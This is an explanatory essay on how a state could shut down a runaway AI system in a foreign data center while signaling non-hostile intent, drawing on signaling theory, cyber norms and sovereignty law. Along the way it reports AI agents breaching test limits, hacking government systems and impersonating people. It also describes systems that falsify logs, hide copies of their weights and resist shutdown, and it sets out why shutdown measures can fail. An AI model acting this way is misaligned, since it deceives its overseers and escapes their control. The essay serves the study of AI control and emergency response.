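# Designing an AI emergency shutdown to signal limited and non-hostile intent

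## What a cross-border emergency shutdown is and why the host may see an attack

An emergency shutdown is an urgent operation to stop an uncontrolled AI system by disabling the computers it runs on. A system is uncontrolled only if it acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot reliably stop it. The company that runs the machines, or the government that regulates it, would handle most such emergencies domestically. A shutdown becomes international when a government carries it out on machines in another country. That government is the acting state, and the country where the data center is located is the host state. There is no public record of any such operation.

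Governments also have no agreed test for when the emergency begins. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a system needed to be stopped.

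### The stages of a shutdown

Whoever carries out a shutdown has to find the hardware, cut it off, confirm that the system has stopped, and then let service resume.

Finding the hardware may be the hardest part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, lists what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work, from tracking chip shipments to monitoring what data centers compute, and covers emergency shutdown in an appendix. In its optimistic case, a rogue system has spread to a few data centers that investigators can trace, for instance by IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet). In its pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, and finding them all may be effectively impossible. *Pulling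 the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), adds that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. In September 2026, volunteers searching for stray AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though a trace on a website doesn't by itself show where the machine that left it is.

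Once the acting state has an address, it can cut electricity, the network connection, or access, meaning the accounts and credentials that let a program use machines and services. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder of six rungs, from lowest to highest: monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, compelling network providers to disconnect it, and disconnecting it from the electrical grid. For each rung they give a reason it might fail. For example, an agent may hold credentials that no human knows about, and blocking the network requires reaching many private firms without missing any path. Disconnecting a data center from the grid may not stop it either, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before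 disaster strikes* also points out that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful systems run across many machines at once.

How much to cut depends on how bad the incident is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts containment measures into three classes:

- Class 0 covers targeted steps that disrupt, at most, a single facility.
- Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or severing parts of the network.
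- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power and production. It would probably affect billions of people, and Gruetzemacher would reserve it for imminent human disempowerment.

On this scale, switching off one foreign data center belongs in the mildest class, Class 0. But the scale measures disruption to infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expressly leaves geopolitics aside, noting only that a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". The framework's escalating steps come from nuclear strategy, where they serve partly to signal intentions, but Gruetzemacher uses them mainly to keep the response proportionate and to settle who must authorize it. The classification does not cover how a foreign government would read a Class 0 measure on its own soil.

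Confirming that the system has stopped can take much longer than stopping it. A contained system may lie dormant, like one Gruetzemacher describes that has hidden copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on consumer devices, ready to start again once the news suggests that the emergency is over. Restoring service too early would recreate the original danger, so the framework requires responders to eliminate the threat before they relax containment. How soon they can do so depends on the type of incident. For accidents, such as automated systems that spiral out of control together, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and reset quickly. If a system actively resists its operators, each measure should stay in place until someone has verified that it is safe to lift. A host government will want to know when its data center will be back in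 service, but in a case of active resistance the acting state may not know.

### Who acts, and with whose consent

If the host shuts the system down itself, most of the diplomatic problem disappears. Some governments are preparing to do so. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and one of its national technical committees issued a response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, a bipartisan proposal called the AI Kill Switch Act would force companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opposes the proposal. Even a willing host may act slowly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States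 could currently cut power to a runaway system quickly and legally, and that if private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Companies may act faster. Axios reports that responders at OpenAI must pause an agent's activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The host may also consent to outside help, in which case the two governments can agree on the limits of the operation. The host could invite foreign engineers in or order the data center's operator to follow their instructions. It might do so after a warning over an incident channel, an agreed line between governments for serious AI incidents. The United States announced such a channel with China in September 2026.

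The hard case is a shutdown without the host's consent. The host may have refused or not answered in time, or the acting state may have judged that it could not safely ask. That state would then have to justify the intrusion afterwards, either as a countermeasure against an earlier wrong or by pleading necessity.

The host's consent also determines which tools the acting state can use. Barnett and colleagues rate periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers as technically ready, but inspectors need permission to enter. Chips that report their own location could in principle help from a distance, but they rate the readiness of this technology as low, meaning it lacks even functional prototypes. They rate espionage as ready. Without the host's cooperation, an acting state would probably rely heavily on espionage, so a safety operation may begin with the same covert work as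 a hostile one.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached across borders or into government systems. Hall reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that an OpenAI agent secretly accessed Australian government health care records during an internal test. Carlson, in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026), describes the system more narrowly as Australia's Medicare statistics reporting service. Other agents tried and failed to get into US and Canadian government websites. Researchers could not say with confidence who was responsible, but the evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026).

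A government can be the source of an AI incident as well as its target. In July 2026, agents in cyber evaluations run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs, and targeted real people and organizations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that AISI's staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, although the activity had run from 25 to 28 July.

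None of these incidents is known to have required a foreign shutdown. OpenAI and AISI were running their own tests and had every reason to end them. The incidents do show that a system operating from one country can reach a government's computers in another, and that the victim may not quickly learn where it came from. So far, there is no publicly known case in which an operator abroad could not or would not stop such a system.

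### An invented case: State A and State B

The following case is invented. A commercial data center in State B has ten halls of equal size, one of which serves State B's government and armed forces. A private firm rents machines in the building, and an AI system running on them has escaped the firm's control and is breaking into the computer systems of hospitals and utilities in State A. State A has traced the AI system to the site and must stop it, but State B has not agreed to any action.

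Colgan and colleagues describe a similar scenario inside the United States. A mid-sized firm runs an agent on leased capacity in a shared data center, and over several weeks the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations while feeding the firm falsified logs. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately capable system on identifiable hardware because a shutdown is most useful in that case. They concede that a shutdown would be unlikely to work if the system could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone could detect it and issue an order. The invented case also assumes a moderately capable system on identifiable hardware, but the shutdown crosses a border.

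In the first hours, B's officials would know that a building serving their armed forces had gone offline and that nobody had warned them. Their technicians might then find that someone had entered the site's control systems beforehand, because State A needed access to find the rented machines and cut them off. A saboteur who wanted to blind B's military before a larger attack could cause the same outage through the same intrusion, also without warning.

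State A may have an innocent reason for its secrecy. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers used to send the order. A warning to the data center might therefore reach the system as well. Because the logs were falsified, the firm can truthfully tell B that its monitoring showed nothing wrong. B can then document the outage, but its only evidence of a runaway system is the word of the state that caused the outage.

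B would also have general reasons to suspect an attack first. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that drone strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Korea Times' opinion piece *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) attributes the strikes to Iran and calls them the first military targeting of a commercial data center. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that such sites will draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm rivals. WilmerHale also cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already placing themselves on critical-infrastructure networks in preparation for a later crisis. State A's preparations would look much like that. B's officials could also point to a 2025 proposal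 by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, summarized by Barnett and colleagues, in which states deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage the work.

A government's response to a cyberattack depends heavily on its first guess about who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario run four times at RAND, with players in the roles of the US president's senior security advisers. A massive cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and, in that case, wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents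 were responsible until the second turn, a week later in game time.

The players' situation only partly matches State B's. They faced an attack by an AI system, not a foreign government's attempt to stop one. The designers also deliberately withheld the answer, so the players' week of doubt doesn't show how long real doubt would last. Still, B would face a similar choice between mobilizing against State A and working with it. The players found a few steps worth taking whoever was to blame, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. If B's officials reasoned the same way, they might accept the disconnection but object to who had carried it out.

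### Four choices and three views

State A cannot quickly change what B already believes about it, but it can decide how to carry out the shutdown. It can disconnect the machines so that B can restore service without replacing equipment or losing data, or it can destroy them. It can cut all ten halls, or it can exempt the government's workload (the computing job or service that a customer runs) by leaving that hall running. It can admit host observers, who represent B and watch the operation or check its records. It can also publish its aims with an end date or a cessation condition (a stated fact or event that obliges it to stop).

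Whether any of this would change B's mind is disputed. One view is that restraint can show intent. A state that meant to cripple B would lose much of what it came for if it spared the military's hall or let B's officials inspect the work, so accepting those limits gives B some evidence that the state wants something else. The opposing view is that B will judge the breach itself, because State A has entered its networks or territory without permission, however carefully. On this view, B will interpret the details in light of its prior belief, meaning how likely it thought hostile intent was before it saw how the operation was designed.

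The limits may also let the system survive, a risk that has little to do with B's opinion. The spared hall is a tenth of the site, and State A may not know whether the system stayed on the machines the firm rented. If B's technicians can undo the disconnection quickly, so can anyone the system has deceived. An end date fixed in advance also conflicts with Gruetzemacher's rule that measures against a resisting system stay in place until verification is complete. If the system returns after State A stops on the promised day, State A will have to break its word or ask B for the help it lacked the first time.

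## The view that restraint can show limited intent

A limit on the operation gives State B evidence of State A's limited intent only if a hostile state would have been less likely to accept that limit. Sparing the military's hall is such evidence if it would hinder a saboteur more than a state that only wants to stop the AI system. B's officials can draw this inference without trusting A, by asking which kind of state would more readily have left that hall alone.

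### Why the cost has to fall on a hostile state

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis drew the underlying distinction between signals and indices. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, explains that signals in this sense are indications of intent that an actor can easily give, while indices demand too much sacrifice, or are too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Scholars now usually call the former cheap talk and the latter costly signals. An announcement by A that it means no harm would be cheap talk, since a hostile state could issue the same text. A military hall that is still running comes closer to an index.

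Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. They sink costs by spending resources up front, for example to mobilize troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make its threats of war believable. For State A, publishing an end date would tie its hands. Months spent building a tool that can cut off one customer's machines and leave the neighboring ones running would be a sunk cost.

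Fearon asked how a state convinces a rival that it cares enough about an issue to fight over it, whereas State A has to convince B that its aims are small. Sunk costs suit that purpose poorly, because using an expensive, precise tool shows that the operation mattered to A, but it would have mattered to a saboteur too. Tied hands work better, because a promise to leave by Friday constrains a state that plans to stay more than one that plans to go, provided somebody will punish a broken promise. B should still be careful. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, but he leaves open why the reasoning that rules out bluffing there fails in some real cases.

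Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds the idea of installment costs, which the sender incurs later rather than at the outset, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Host observers would impose this kind of cost on A for as long as B's technicians could examine its work. But CSET was considering AI policy commitments, such as promises to test models, made by governments that had not just broken into someone else's data center.

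The theory closest to A's problem is about reassurance, meaning how states that intend no harm can convince each other of it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that they can if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. Kydd discusses the result in the context of Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure other states at the end of the Cold War.

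Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's reasoning as a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A benign player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if it defects while the other cooperates. A hostile player gets 1 point for mutual cooperation and 2 for defecting while the other cooperates. Either type loses a point if it cooperates and the other defects, and gets nothing if both defect. Restraint is informative because being exploited is equally bad for both types, but only the hostile type gives up a gain by cooperating.

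With these payoffs, a benign player who has only one chance to play should cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely benign than not. If *t* is the probability that the other player is benign, and benign players cooperate while hostile ones defect, cooperating brings 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average and defecting brings *t*, so cooperating is better when *t* exceeds one half. A host that thinks hostile intent somewhat more likely than not should therefore defect, but a moderate amount of evidence that the other player is benign could make cooperating the better choice.

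Kydd's solution is to have the players meet twice and to choose the right stakes for the first meeting. If those stakes are too low, a hostile player will cooperate in order to exploit its partner later, when there is more to win. If they are too high, a benign player won't risk cooperating at all. Between these extremes, benign players cooperate and hostile players defect, so the first move reveals each player's type.

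The payoffs also determine how wide that middle range is. When each player thinks the other is 40% likely to be benign, the first meeting must matter between 0.8 and 4 times as much as the second. At 10%, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25 times. The range is narrow for two very distrustful states, but it never disappears. This is Kydd's answer to offensive realists, who argue that states must always assume the worst about each other. When Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory, restraint built trust as predicted, though less than the theory implied, and it worked less well when trust started low.

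An emergency shutdown differs from this game in ways that mostly hurt State A. In the game, both players move at the same time and know the stakes of both rounds, whereas in a shutdown A moves alone and begins with an intrusion. B therefore sees something that resembles defection before it sees any restraint. B also can't be sure what the second round is. If A is planning a much larger attack next week, it gives up little by sparing one hall today to keep B calm. Sparing the hall is therefore strong evidence of limited intent only if the hall was among the most valuable targets a hostile A could have hit.

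Restraint may set back an honest State A too, since the AI system may survive in the exempted hall. The limits that best show A's intent are those that a safety-minded state can accept with little risk but a saboteur can't. One such limit may be for A to remove its own access to the site afterwards. This would deprive a saboteur of a way back in during wartime, but would take little from a state that had confirmed the system was gone.

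### How far B should change its mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a limit should change B's belief about hostile intent. As an invented example, suppose B initially thinks hostile intent is 60% likely. B also thinks a safety-minded state would show a given restraint 90% of the time, and a hostile one 30% of the time.

Of 100 operations that look like this one, 60 would be hostile and 40 safety-minded. The restraint would appear in 18 of the hostile operations and 36 of the safety-minded ones. Since 18 of the 54 restrained operations are hostile, B's estimate of the probability of hostile intent falls from 60% to 33%. If a hostile state would show the restraint only 10% of the time, 6 of 42 restrained operations would be hostile, and the probability would fall to 14%.

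The example so far assumes that B reads the operation correctly, but in the first hours of an outage it may not. B's technicians might conclude that A tried to cut the military hall and failed, or they might blame A for a backup generator that broke down on its own. Suppose B is wrong 30% of the time, whether or not A showed restraint, and a hostile state would still show restraint only 10% of the time. B would then see restraint in about 47 of the 100 operations, and about 20 of those would be hostile. Most of those 20 would have shown no restraint, and B would have misread them. Seeing restraint would therefore lower the probability of hostile intent only to about 44%.

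| Chance that a hostile state shows the restraint | How often B reads the operation correctly | Hostile intent if B sees restraint | Hostile intent if B sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | Always | 33% | 91% |
| 10% | Always | 14% | 93% |
| 10% | 70% of the time | 44% | 74% |

In the top row, a hostile state copies the restraint as often as an honest state shows it, so B learns nothing. The bottom row shows the effect of poor visibility on the best of the signals, including a danger for an honest State A. If A spares the hall and B fails to notice, B's estimate of hostile intent rises from 60% to 74%, leaving A worse off than if B had drawn no conclusion from the hall. A limit therefore has to disadvantage a hostile state that adopts it and be visible to the host.

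Nobody has measured these probabilities for an emergency shutdown, and B's analysts would have to guess them under pressure. The arithmetic is still useful for testing an argument, because anyone who claims that sparing the military hall would reassure B is also making a claim about how often a saboteur would spare it. B's officials can dispute both that number and the starting probability. If B begins 90% sure of hostile intent, it would still be 50% sure after seeing restraint that only one hostile state in ten would show.

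A hostile state that has decided to disguise its operation will probably adopt several limits together, so each additional limit is weaker evidence against hostile intent than it would be alone. Suppose A spares the hall and also admits host observers, and each act is three times as likely from a safety-minded state as from a hostile one. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would lower the probability of hostile intent from 60% to 14%, and four such limits would lower it below 2%. But this multiplication assumes that, among hostile states, showing one limit makes another no more likely.

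Suppose 80% of the hostile states that spare the hall would also admit observers, compared with 90% of the safety-minded states that spare it. If B put the probability of hostile intent at 33% after seeing the hall spared, it should lower that only to 31% when A admits observers. For each further limit, B should ask how much harder that limit would be to accept for a state already faking the others. B's errors about different limits can also be linked. If B knows about all four limits only from logs that A supplied, one forged set of logs could leave it wrong about all of them.

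### Restraint that operators can build in

People who plan cyber operations have tried to define restraint in practice. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) calls for governments to agree on technical practices that make intent clearer. Spies and saboteurs often enter a network with the same techniques and tools, so the victim faces the same ambiguity as B, and the difference may appear only when the intruders begin to copy data or cause damage. Even damage can mislead, because a careless spy may break something by accident and the victim may take it for an attack.

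Operators should test their tools on simulated networks before using them, choose targets individually, and avoid prohibited targets throughout the operation, including on the way in. Russian state hackers, by contrast, have gone through medical devices to reach other systems when a less dangerous route would have worked. Self-spreading code should have boundaries, check what kind of system it has reached, and include a kill switch. Operators should also keep criminals from using the backdoors they install, and log their actions for their superiors to review. State A would therefore need to avoid entering the data center through the government's hall, use a tool that acts only on the rented machines, and keep a record it could later show to B.

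Adams and colleagues compare two espionage campaigns, and judge the SolarWinds hack somewhat responsible and the Microsoft Exchange hack irresponsible. In the SolarWinds hack, Russian operators put a backdoor into widely used software but disabled almost all the copies without using them, and concentrated on a smaller number of networks. In the Exchange hack, which the White House attributed to Chinese government operatives, the intruders installed backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could then use them for ransomware.

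The comparison shows that experts can recognize restraint from technical evidence, but it counts against the expectation that restraint brings a milder response. SolarWinds led to an emergency meeting of the National Security Council, congressional hearings and a promise of action from President-elect Biden. The more reckless Exchange campaign never held the attention of the public or of many policymakers. SolarWinds also reached the State and Treasury departments, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of restraint. It does suggest that the US government reacted at least as much to who had been hacked as to how carefully the hackers had acted. The favorable assessment also came more than six months after the first alarm, far too late for a State B deciding whether to mobilize.

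Adams and colleagues also caution that observers should judge a state's conduct over time, since one misfire doesn't prove that the state is irresponsible. By the same reasoning, one careful shutdown wouldn't prove to B that A is responsible, and B may give more weight to A's earlier conduct in B's networks, if B knows of it.

Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) considers the same problem from the victim's perspective. Interface, a European technology policy institute, lists seven "red flags" that should lead the affected state to respond firmly. Several correspond to choices that A will face. One is physical destruction, partly because rebooting can't restore a wrecked turbine. Another is interfering with military assets such as air defenses, which Interface regards as clear preparation for armed conflict. A third is losing control of one's own tools. A avoids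 all three if it disconnects the machines instead of destroying them, spares the military hall and keeps its code confined to the site.

The operation may still raise other flags. One covers access that an intruder plants in civilian critical infrastructure to disrupt it later, though Interface concedes that observers often can't tell whether disruption is the goal. If B counts the data center as critical infrastructure, A's preparations could raise that flag before the shutdown begins. For injury and death, Interface judges an operation by its effects, regardless of intent, so A's good intentions would not count if one of the commercial halls runs a hospital's records and a patient dies during the outage.

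Avoiding every flag also doesn't prove that an operation is friendly, because a patient adversary could avoid them too. Interface drew on 34 interviews with members of a working group and a survey with 29 respondents, and the group paid particular attention to Chinese campaigns. Interface's list therefore reflects what cybersecurity specialists think victims should object to, and it isn't evidence that any government has ever viewed an intruder more favorably for staying within the limits.

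Britain has gone further than most proposals by publishing principles for its own offensive cyber operations. The National Cyber Force, which Britain created in 2020 to conduct these operations, states in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) that they should be accountable, precise and calibrated. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this means that operations must comply with domestic and international law, operators must time and target them precisely, and planners must carefully assess their intended impact.

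State A would do well to follow all three principles, but B could directly observe little except the precision, because A's legal review and impact estimate would take place inside A's government. Publishing the principles in advance still has some value as a way of tying hands, because B can compare what A did with what it said it would do, and a large gap would damage A's reputation.

The British document also shows that an operation can be careful without being open. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Discloses Offensive Cyber Capabilities Principles*, the National Cyber Force follows a "doctrine of cognitive effect", under which it tries to weaken an adversary's confidence in its technology and in the information that technology provides. Its work can include covert operations that disable an adversary's systems. Such an operation may be lawful, precise and well calibrated and still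 be intended to leave the target unsure of what happened. If A had published a similar doctrine, B would have reason to wonder whether the orderly outage in its data center was an application of it.

### Severity and the escalation ladder

Whereas those proposals mostly concern the conduct of a single operation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to fix in advance what each level of attack would mean. Their deterrence proposal relies on threats of sabotage, so to prevent a limited act of sabotage from starting a war, they want governments to agree on an escalation ladder, a shared ranking of hostile acts by severity. Their example has five levels, from mildest to most severe:

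1. Espionage against an AI developer's communications, devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights or secretly degrading its training.
3. Overt sabotage, such as cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, or deleting code.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

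If State A cut off the rented machines remotely, and B could see that it had, the operation would fall on the third level. The number of sites matters as much as the method on this ladder. If the AI system had copied itself to a dozen data centers and A acted against all of them, the operation could reach the top level, where B would be entitled to see it as part of wider hostilities, even though A's purpose had not changed. If A left some sites alone to stay lower on the ladder, the system could keep running there.

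A shared ladder would help B judge how serious the operation was, but not its purpose. The levels describe sabotage of a rival's AI project, which is one of the hostile motives B might suspect. A state trying to cripple B's AI industry and a state trying to stop a runaway system could both choose the third level. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend developing cyberattacks that leave few visible signs, because these would cause little diplomatic damage. Concealment suits a saboteur who wants to avoid a quarrel, but a state that wants credit for its restraint needs the host to see what it did.

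Their proposal for distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary ones is more useful to State A. They suggest that rivals open their facilities to inspection, so that a state considering sabotage can avoid data centers that only run consumer AI services. In the invented case, A could exempt workloads more accurately if it knew what each hall contained. But most of that information would have to come from B, before the emergency.

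In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a similar system of deterrence by sabotage and are unsure whether it would be stable. They suggest that responses should not jump sharply in severity, that states should communicate better about which violations will lead to escalation, and that there should be clear ways to de-escalate. They list how a state could keep retaliation "narrowly focused and communicated clearly" as an open research question, and the view that restraint can show limited intent depends on the answer.

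Barnett and Scher suggest that a state might demonstrate that its strikes would hit data centers and not cities. Sparing cities would rule out the worst interpretation of a military strike. This would help State A less, because B already knows that A targeted a data center and spared B's cities. B needs to know why A chose that data center and whether A will stop there.

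## The view that the host will judge the breach, whatever the design

Skeptics doubt that State B could learn State A's purpose from the way A carried out the shutdown. They argue that B's officials would have to deal with the outage before they had any reliable account of the reasons for it, and that what those officials already believed about A would affect how they interpreted it. They add that A may have legally wronged B simply by entering the data center without permission.

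### Effects before reasons

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who studies state hacking, told Kuo (2020), in *The Hacker and the State*, that hackers' tools are "very bad for signaling", because they often need secrecy and hacking operations are hard to interpret. He compares signaling to changing how an opponent plays a hand of poker, and thinks hacking is better suited to "shaping", which is more like stacking the deck. Much of the scholarship on signaling grew out of nuclear crises, in which governments tried to convey resolve without using the weapons. A host can't see an intruder decide to leave a data hall alone in the way it can see troops stop at a border.

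State A couldn't easily solve this by being more open. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) explains that an attacker can lose access within minutes if defenders learn of the plan and repair the weakness it depends on. If B's technicians found A's foothold before the shutdown, they would close it as a matter of routine and unknowingly protect the AI system.

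They would also learn little from the foothold about what A wanted. Borghard and Lonergan cite US Cyber Command planners' assessment that the first 90% of the work is the same for reconnaissance, defense and attack in cyberspace, because each requires locating a target. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about crises between the United States and China, describes how this could lead to war. A state discovers an intrusion that could enable a severe attack, can't easily distinguish it from espionage, and responds with force. The article acknowledges that scholars disagree about how likely this is. But if B reacted at that stage, A would not yet have had a chance to show restraint.

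Even after the shutdown, the pattern of damage may not reflect what A intended. Borghard and Lonergan point out that malware which brings down one system may not affect another with a different software patch. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, almost all running one version of Windows. Its victims had old software in common and were not individually selected. If B's military hall stayed up while its neighbors went down, B's technicians could reasonably suspect that the hall ran different software.

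Providence's *21st Century Cyberwarfare* (2024) disputes Buchanan's view with the example of Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that published the tools and methods of Chinese state-backed hackers and announced that it was challenging them. The message was clear, but the group conveyed it in a written statement, and its targets still didn't know who had sent it. The example shows that hackers can explain their intent in words, but not that a target can infer it from the hack itself.

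A clear, limited operation could still frighten B. "The Illusion of Restraint", a chapter by four researchers from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, argues that even when technical damage is limited or quickly repaired, the main strategic effects of a cyber operation are on what people think and feel, including fear, humiliation and loss of trust. The chapter appears in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The chapter cites an assessment that the most significant consequence of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia may have been their psychological effects on decision-makers and the public. In the invented case, B's public would learn that a foreign government could switch off part of a building that serves their armed forces. Sparing the military's hall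 might reassure B about A's aims, but it might also remind B how much further A could have gone.

The chapter also describes Russia's and China's distinctive views of cyber operations. Russian doctrine treats them as part of a continuous "information confrontation", in which hackers break into computers largely to shape perceptions and influence politics. Chinese doctrine likewise combines technical operations with psychological and legal ones. An official trained in either tradition might see a contained outage followed by a reassuring explanation as a well-planned influence operation.

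The researchers still see value in restraint. They defend the principles of precision, accountability and calibration set out by the National Cyber Force, which funded the collection, but argue that Britain applies them too narrowly, to technical effects alone. They recommend openness, rapid factual communication and clear attribution to limit the psychological harm of hostile operations. This advice is meant for a democracy dealing with attacks on itself. A would be using it to calm B after entering B's networks, so B would have less reason to trust what A said.

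### A host that expects a trap

B may also be so suspicious of A that no feasible design would reassure it. In an interview the Los Angeles Times published in May 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American diplomatic initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He was discussing the two countries' 2024 talks on AI risk in Geneva. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

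If a proposal to limit AI looks like a trap, an uninvited shutdown of Chinese computers would presumably look worse. Suppose B begins 95% sure that A's intent is hostile. The previous section's most favorable figures assume that only one hostile state in ten would spare the military's hall. Even with those figures, B would be about 68% sure of hostile intent after seeing A spare it.

A host that expects traps would probably reject that one-in-ten figure as well, because a good trap has to look harmless. Its suspicion would then both raise the initial probability and weaken the evidence that could have lowered it.

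The Geneva talks suggest that B might also doubt that AI systems can escape control at all. If so, it would struggle to believe that even a friendly country's shutdown was meant for safety. A would have to persuade B that the danger was real before B would give much weight to A's careful treatment of the other halls.

Sullivan's remark is one American official's interpretation of Chinese thinking, and it concerns diplomacy, not an emergency in which hospitals are under attack. The same Los Angeles Times article also gives reasons to think such suspicion can ease. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. By May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, had prompted discussions about an emergency channel. In the second case, both governments could now see a worrying system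 for themselves. This suggests that State A might do more to change B's mind by providing evidence about the runaway system that B can check than by making the shutdown precise.

The suspicion is mutual. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newspaper that people in the American AI community wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications hides a secret program to build artificial general intelligence. Americans would have similar doubts if China shut down a data center in Virginia.

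### The intrusion as an injury in itself

Even if B accepted that A meant no further harm, it could object that A had no right to enter. Sovereignty in international law gives each state authority over its territory, including the public and private computers there. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule that a cyber operation can break, or only a principle behind other rules. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, part of an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-affiliated research center, lists 16 states that treat it as a rule, including France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Canada and Iran. Only Britain has adopted the opposing view, though the general counsel of the US Department of Defense has partly endorsed it.

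If A took the British view, it could say that entering the data center broke no rule of sovereignty, although the operation might still break the bans on coercive intervention and the use of force. That argument would hardly satisfy B if B took the French view. B's officials would use their own reading of the law to decide whether their country had been wronged.

States that accept the rule also disagree about what breaks it. France holds that any unauthorized entry into a state's systems does, and Iran has taken a similar position. Several other states follow the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by a group of legal experts, whose test depends mainly on what the operation did. The table applies these tests to a shutdown that A carries out remotely.

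| What would make the operation a breach | A cuts off only the rented machines | A cuts off all ten halls |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized entry (French view) | Breach | Breach |
| Physical damage or injury | Only if equipment breaks or someone is hurt | The same, but with more people depending on the site |
| Loss of functionality | Disputed if B can easily restore service | Disputed if B can easily restore service |
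| Interference with essential government functions | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
| Taking over a government function, such as law enforcement | Arguable | Arguable |

The last row is arguable because A would in effect be policing machines on B's territory. If A sent agents into the building to do this, the manual's experts would have agreed that it violated B's sovereignty, except for a few who exempted espionage.

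On the French view, the skeptics are right that no design can avoid a breach. On the other tests, the design could determine whether there is a breach, but making the outage reversible may not be enough to avoid one. CCDCOE analyzes a hypothetical attack that floods a state-run hospital's website with traffic for two days during a pandemic. The attack damages no equipment, but people can't get their virus test results. CCDCOE concludes that the attack violates sovereignty because it interferes with the government's management of the health crisis. If one of B's commercial halls served a public hospital, A could break the rule in the same way without touching the government's own hall.

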